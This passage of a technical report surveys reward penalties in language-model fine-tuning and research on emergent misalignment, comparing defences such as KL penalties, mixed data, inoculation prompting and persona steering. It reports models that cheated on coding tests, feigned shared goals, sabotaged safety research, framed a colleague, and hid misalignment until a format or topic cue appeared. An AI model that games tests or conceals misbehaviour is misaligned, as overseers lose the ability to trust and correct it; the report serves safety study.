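which penalises both divergences. In the example of the compliments, with β at 0.1, the rate could then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 9 in 10,000, instead of to 69%. The change does much less for responses that are already common. If the reference model chooses equally often between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the new penalty still allows odds of about 3,000 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1. It is therefore a good defence against new quirks and a weak one against a shift between two familiar kinds of answer.

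Huang and colleagues also show how the change protects against gaps in the feedback. One version of their example has four responses:

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and good | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Rare and bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |
| Useless | 40% | 0 | 0 | under 1% | 2% |

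The feedback includes neither of the rare responses, so the estimated rewards rank them in the wrong order. The last two columns apply the researchers' formulas with β at 0.1. DPO puts almost all of its probability on a response that nobody has judged. The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference model, 0.03 after DPO and 0.36 with the new method.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty by another route. Let c be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward on the reference model's responses. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

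true gain ≥ (training gain − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared)) / c

If c is 0.8 and the training reward rises by 1 for a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the same rise takes a divergence of 4, the formula doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises at all. The recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − c²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that a weakly correlated reward therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model. But c depends on the true reward, which developers can't observe directly.

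In a test with language models, a larger reward model supplied the true score. These are medians over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | True score |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Having a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better, its results varied less between runs, and it worked over a wider range of strengths.

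Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that when an AI agent acts over many steps, small changes to each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step let typical glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked much better there than penalising changes in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they may not be for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

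A more recent proposal uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + chi-squared) at order 2. In the example with the one-in-a-billion responses, the divergence is 0.15 at order 1 and 11.5 at order 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a fixed limit on the divergence at any order above 1 also limits the average reward, even for many heavy-tailed rewards.

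The best policy also differs from the one under a KL penalty. At order 2, it multiplies each response's original probability by how far the reward exceeds a threshold. A response 10 points above the threshold gets a multiplier ten times as large as a response 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β at 1, the multiplier would be about 8,000 times as large. Responses below the threshold get zero probability, which could be a problem if some users prefer them.

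Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to make them heavy-tailed. The score from a stronger, independent reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

They found a similar difference when a policy learned to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences, some of which earned abnormally high scores. This result makes the 2024 tests less reassuring, but the setup was artificial because the reward model received only the response and not the prompt.

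These comparisons used the same β for every penalty. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders imposed a heavier penalty. The small differences in Laidlaw and colleagues' tuned comparison suggest that a KL penalty with a larger β might have closed some of the gap.

### Setting β and deciding when to stop

A developer can decide how much any one reward may multiply the odds between two responses, then use the w/β formula to choose a starting β and weight for that reward. The cap is a worst case, so the next step is to train with several values of β and compare the results using judgements kept out of training.

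Those judgements are also needed to decide when to stop training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a good indicator of summary quality. If developers save checkpoints often, they can go back to the best one, which may come well before training has used all the data.

Average KL divergence can also stay low when a model's behavior changes greatly for a small share of users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful encouragement to 2% of its users. Suppose this encouragement appeared in 1% of replies to those users before training and became almost certain afterward. The KL divergence for those users would be about 4.6, but the average over all users would rise by only 0.09. Developers should therefore check the prompts with the highest KL divergence as well as the average.

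### Training without a reference model

Reasoning training now often leaves out the KL penalty, as DAPO did. In June 2026, Yao and colleagues wrote the standard objective as expected reward alone and limited only the distance from the policy that had generated the current responses.

There are good reasons to drop the penalty. A correct answer to a maths problem is still correct when the model reaches it in an unfamiliar way, so the reward is less likely to be wrong when the model has moved far from the reference model. Long chains of reasoning may also require a large change in behaviour. Dropping the penalty also saves the computing needed to run a second model.

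When β is zero, w/β is infinite. If the run includes a reward for friendliness or user clicks, only the other rewards and the length of the run limit how far that reward can push the model. A developer can keep the penalty for prompts that a reward model scores and drop it for prompts with checkable answers. This again penalizes movement away from the starting model on the first group, though training on the second can still change how the model answers the first.

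### Resetting the reference model

A penalty limits drift only while the reference model stays the same, and developers usually choose a new reference model for each generation. Suppose each generation starts from the previous one's final model, uses it as the reference, and trains on the same reward r with the same penalty strength β. If the first generation starts from π₀, it ends at π₀ × e^(r/β), up to a constant, and the second ends at π₀ × e^(2r/β). After n generations, the exponent is nr/β, the same as after a single run with β divided by n.

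With a weight of 1 and β at 1, one generation can multiply the odds by 2.7. Ten generations can multiply them by 22,000, as much as a single run can with β at 0.1. Each generation passes its own check, but these checks don't limit the total. The same arithmetic applies to resets partway through a single run.

A new generation often starts from a freshly pretrained model, which partly prevents drift from carrying over from the previous generation. But its supervised fine-tuning data may include the previous generation's responses, which is how mentions of goblins spread between OpenAI's models.

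Resets can help when they come with new feedback. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who divides training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If the curve keeps its shape and the distances covered in each round add up to d, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k, because each reward model has to be accurate only over a short distance. They did not test these assumptions. The benefit also depends on new judgements that correct the old reward model's errors. If the new raters share the old ones' tastes, each round pushes the model further in the same direction.

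Small steps can add up quickly, as with repeated updates in one direction. Ten generations, each with a KL divergence of 1 from the one before, could end at a KL divergence of 100 from the first model.

A developer can guard against this by keeping one old model as a permanent reference. KL divergence may be impossible to compute between models that split text into different tokens, but both models can answer the same fixed set of prompts. The developer can then count how often each model flatters, refuses or takes a political side, and investigate when the odds of any of these behaviors differ from the reference model's by more than a set factor, even if they have barely changed since the previous generation.

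## Keeping a narrow signal from changing behaviour elsewhere

Limiting a signal's strength, or how far the model moves, doesn't necessarily prevent spillover, because even a small movement can affect many subjects. OpenAI's goblins were a harmless example of spillover. In the harmful kind, called emergent misalignment, training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

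### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports misaligned answers to ordinary questions 20% of the time, and to questions altered to resemble coding tasks 65% of the time. The 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and Tan's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

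Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The code alone doesn't explain the result, and the model may have been learning what kind of assistant would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it also pretended to share its developers' goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful aims.

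Later work has confirmed that this sometimes happens. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code became misaligned consistently. Both had over 200 billion parameters. Smaller models are more vulnerable to other data than to insecure code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with seven billion parameters gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 20% to 26% of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice.

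Replications of the reinforcement learning result have also been mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but misalignment was inconsistent. In the worst run, misalignment averaged 14.8% over six tests, mostly because the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 71% of trials of one test. Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

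### Why limiting the size of a change may not help

Kaczér and colleagues cite one explanation for why narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere, from Soligo, Turner and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). On this account, learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change to a model's parameters than learning to behave badly in only one area, because the narrow change must also encode where the model should not behave badly. If this is right, limiting the size of updates could favour the broad change over the narrow one.

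*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates the broad change in a small set of activation directions that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the gradient left it at 26.6%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment. A cap on bad examples per subject could therefore make spillover worse if the excess examples moved to other subjects.

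### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen models on four sets of bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They measured misalignment on general questions and on questions about the training subject. The second measure shows how much a defence interferes with learning from the training data, because a defence that stops a model learning bad legal advice might also stop it learning something useful. They separately trained a smaller model on maths with GRPO. The table averages the results over the four sets, with one run for each.

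| Defence | Misaligned elsewhere, 7B model | Misaligned elsewhere, 32B model | Learned the narrow lesson, 7B | Learned the narrow lesson, 32B | Maths accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 35.7% | 44.4% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 2.8% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 87.7% |
| 5% general data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 5.2% | 35.5% | 41.2% | 91.3% |
| 5% general data, selected | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.3% | 40.7% | – |
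| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 4.5% | 34.6% | 31.7% | 91.0% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 0.6% | 22.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |

Before training, the maths model scored 66.3%. A sixth defence, which penalised changes in the model's activations on the training data, had almost no effect on spillover.

### A KL penalty on unrelated prompts

The KL penalty in the table discourages the model from changing its answers even on the task it is supposed to learn. In another test, Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty never got above 1%.

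A developer can instead apply the penalty to prompts that have nothing to do with the task:

loss = task loss + λ × average KL divergence on the unrelated prompts

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change freely on the task, but the penalty discourages it from changing its answers to unrelated prompts, such as questions about medicine or history. In the swapped-symbols example, this should let the model learn the new meanings, provided that the unrelated prompts contain no ordinary arithmetic. The extra computation comes from running both the model and the reference model on those prompts.

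Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this version, so their figures don't show how well it works. They report that Soligo and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, and that the misalignment came back after a little training without the penalty. A developer should therefore keep the penalty on through any later stage that uses the same data. The penalty also protects behaviour only on the kinds of prompts in the unrelated set, and it preserves the reference model's faults too.

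A KL penalty may make a reasoning model's cheating harder to detect from its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of the same model, one without the penalty and one with its weight, β, set to 0.02. Both learned to cheat at similar rates, but with the penalty the written reasoning more often described an honest attempt before the model cheated anyway. This is only weak evidence because it comes from two runs.

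### Mixing in general data

Adding ordinary examples of good answers gives training a reason not to change the model everywhere. The best results came from choosing examples that a misaligned model finds hard to predict. Kaczér and colleagues scored each one by

(misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / aligned model's loss

An answer with losses of 2 and 1 scores 1, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1 scores 0.1. The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the team removed them. With the 7B model, adding 5% selected data cut misalignment by about 95% and didn't stop the model from learning the narrow lesson. With the 32B model, adding 5% selected data did little better than adding the same amount of random data.

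But mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25%. With the same system prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

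The cue can also be a topic. In a second experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When a reward applies to one product or personality, that product or personality is the same kind of cue, and a developer who never tests the model with the cue present could easily miss the effect.

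Developers can also train a model on good data after the bad data. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, so little misalignment remained. Anthropic had less success with its cheating models. Safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

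### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is requested or acceptable, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that this works because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change. Suppose a model chooses insecure over secure code 10% of the time without the instruction and 80% with it. In this two-way choice, the strength of the push from an insecure example is one minus the probability of choosing insecure code, or 0.9 without the instruction and 0.2 with it.

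This fits a second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), which found that instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly also protect against it better. The paper also warns that what the model learns under the instruction, including wanted skills, may carry over only partly to prompts without it. If 80% carries over, a 40-point gain in training becomes 32 points in use. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the instruction only on examples that mix good and bad behaviour, and training on clean examples without it.

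In Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs, inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still cheated, but were about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the message in advance, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under adversarial questioning. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on that behaviour.

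Inoculation can leave behind a trigger for the behaviour it suppresses. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, and shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Inoculation mostly prevented this, but when the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also gave their name as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the training instruction.

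The training instruction was a weaker trigger for misaligned answers when training more closely resembled reinforcement learning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, then tested on general questions with the training instruction present. It gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the general questions when it had learned from another model's responses, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. In a second model, including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the trigger. These effects may partly explain why Anthropic's results were better, though its tests also left out the training instruction.

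Some of the apparent protection from inoculation prompting may not depend on the instruction's meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that an arbitrary fixed prompt can also stop a trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. Developers should therefore compare inoculation with an irrelevant prompt of similar length, and vary the wording during training.

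### Steering with persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a related method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that changes the model's activations instead of its prompt. A developer builds the vector for a trait such as malice much as Goodfire built its probe, by averaging the difference in activations between responses under a malicious instruction and under a helpful one. During training, the developer adds this vector at one layer:

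steered activation = activation + α × persona vector

The vector supplies the trait, so training has less reason to build it into the parameters. After training, the developer removes the vector.

In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, this suppressed spillover best, but it interfered heavily with learning the narrow task. It also failed in reinforcement learning, where the model learned nothing with α at 1, and maths accuracy fell well below its starting level with α at 5. That drop probably happened because the steered model also generated the responses it learned from.

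The vector can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained models on data that taught them to make things up, while steering with a vector for that trait. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, yet the model still showed the trait at a rate of 77%. In a Llama model steered with a vector for sycophancy, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores barely moved in either case, so a capability test would not have revealed either change.

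Blocking a trait's internal features is an alternative to adding them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised the model for strengthening a fixed set of features and cut misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the task. With prolonged training, the misalignment returned, possibly through other features or layers.

### When outputs become training data

None of these defences stops a habit from passing to the next model when that model is trained on the current one's responses, as happened with the goblins. Selecting which responses to reuse can also make the habit more common each time. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a quirk, and those responses are twice as likely as others to pass a quality filter. About 2% of the selected responses then contain it. If each new model reproduces the rate in its training data and the developer applies the same filter again, the share rises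 to about 4% and then 7%.

Filtering works when a computer can detect the habit, as with creature words. It is less useful when good and bad behaviour occur in the same responses, because removing those responses also removes much of what the developer wanted to teach. A filter can also miss a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study, *Subliminal Learning*, in which misalignment passed from one model to another through training on outputs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among cases where the training data had no obvious connection to the behaviour.

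Provenance records give developers another way to find affected data. For each generated response, developers can store the model and checkpoint that wrote it, the system prompt, the rewards used up to that point and the score used to select it. If a reward later proves faulty, they can remove or regenerate all the responses it affected. They can also treat those responses as one source and cap them together.

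The checkpoint that generated a response matters more than the prompt, because goblin mentions also rose in responses without the Nerdy prompt. Deleting only the Nerdy responses would have left many of those mentions in the data. It is safer to regenerate the data with a checkpoint from before the reward took effect. Records of how the data was generated aren't enough on their own to identify a faulty reward, and they don't cover text from the web or from another company's model. No published experiment seems to have measured how much spillover these records prevent.

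### Measuring spillover and deciding when to stop

Stopping early can prevent some spillover. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints while training on insecure code and looked for the last one in each run that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, these checkpoints had learned 93% of the task. In one run the last safe checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps, and in another after 36, so no fixed number of steps would have suited both.

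"Safe" here means that the test found no statistically significant difference, which is more likely with a smaller test. One early-stopped model also behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts, so stopping had hidden the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried other learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping early may therefore always sacrifice some of the learning.

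A developer can turn these results into a procedure:

1. Before training, list the behaviours that should stay fixed, such as honesty, refusals and political balance. Score each one separately. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, with about 400 test items for each, and found that models with the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in how they misbehaved.
2. Remove test items on the subject of the training, since a change there is not spillover. Then make a second version of the test with cues from training, such as its format, its system prompt or its topic. Include tasks where the model acts as an agent.
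3. Train a control on the same prompts without the signal under test. For a dataset of bad answers, the control gets good answers to the same questions.
4. Test both models at every checkpoint, with and without the cues. Measure capability, coherence and refusals too, because a confused model can look misaligned and one that refuses everything can look safe.
5. Set the largest acceptable increase over the control in advance, and stop when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval exceeds it. With no bad answers out of 100, the true rate could still be about 3%. With none out of 400, it could be about 0.75%. Under this rule, a test that is too small stops the run instead of approving it.
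6. Go back to the last checkpoint that passed, and test it on questions that played no part in choosing it. Repeat the tests after any later training, since misalignment can return once a defence is gone.
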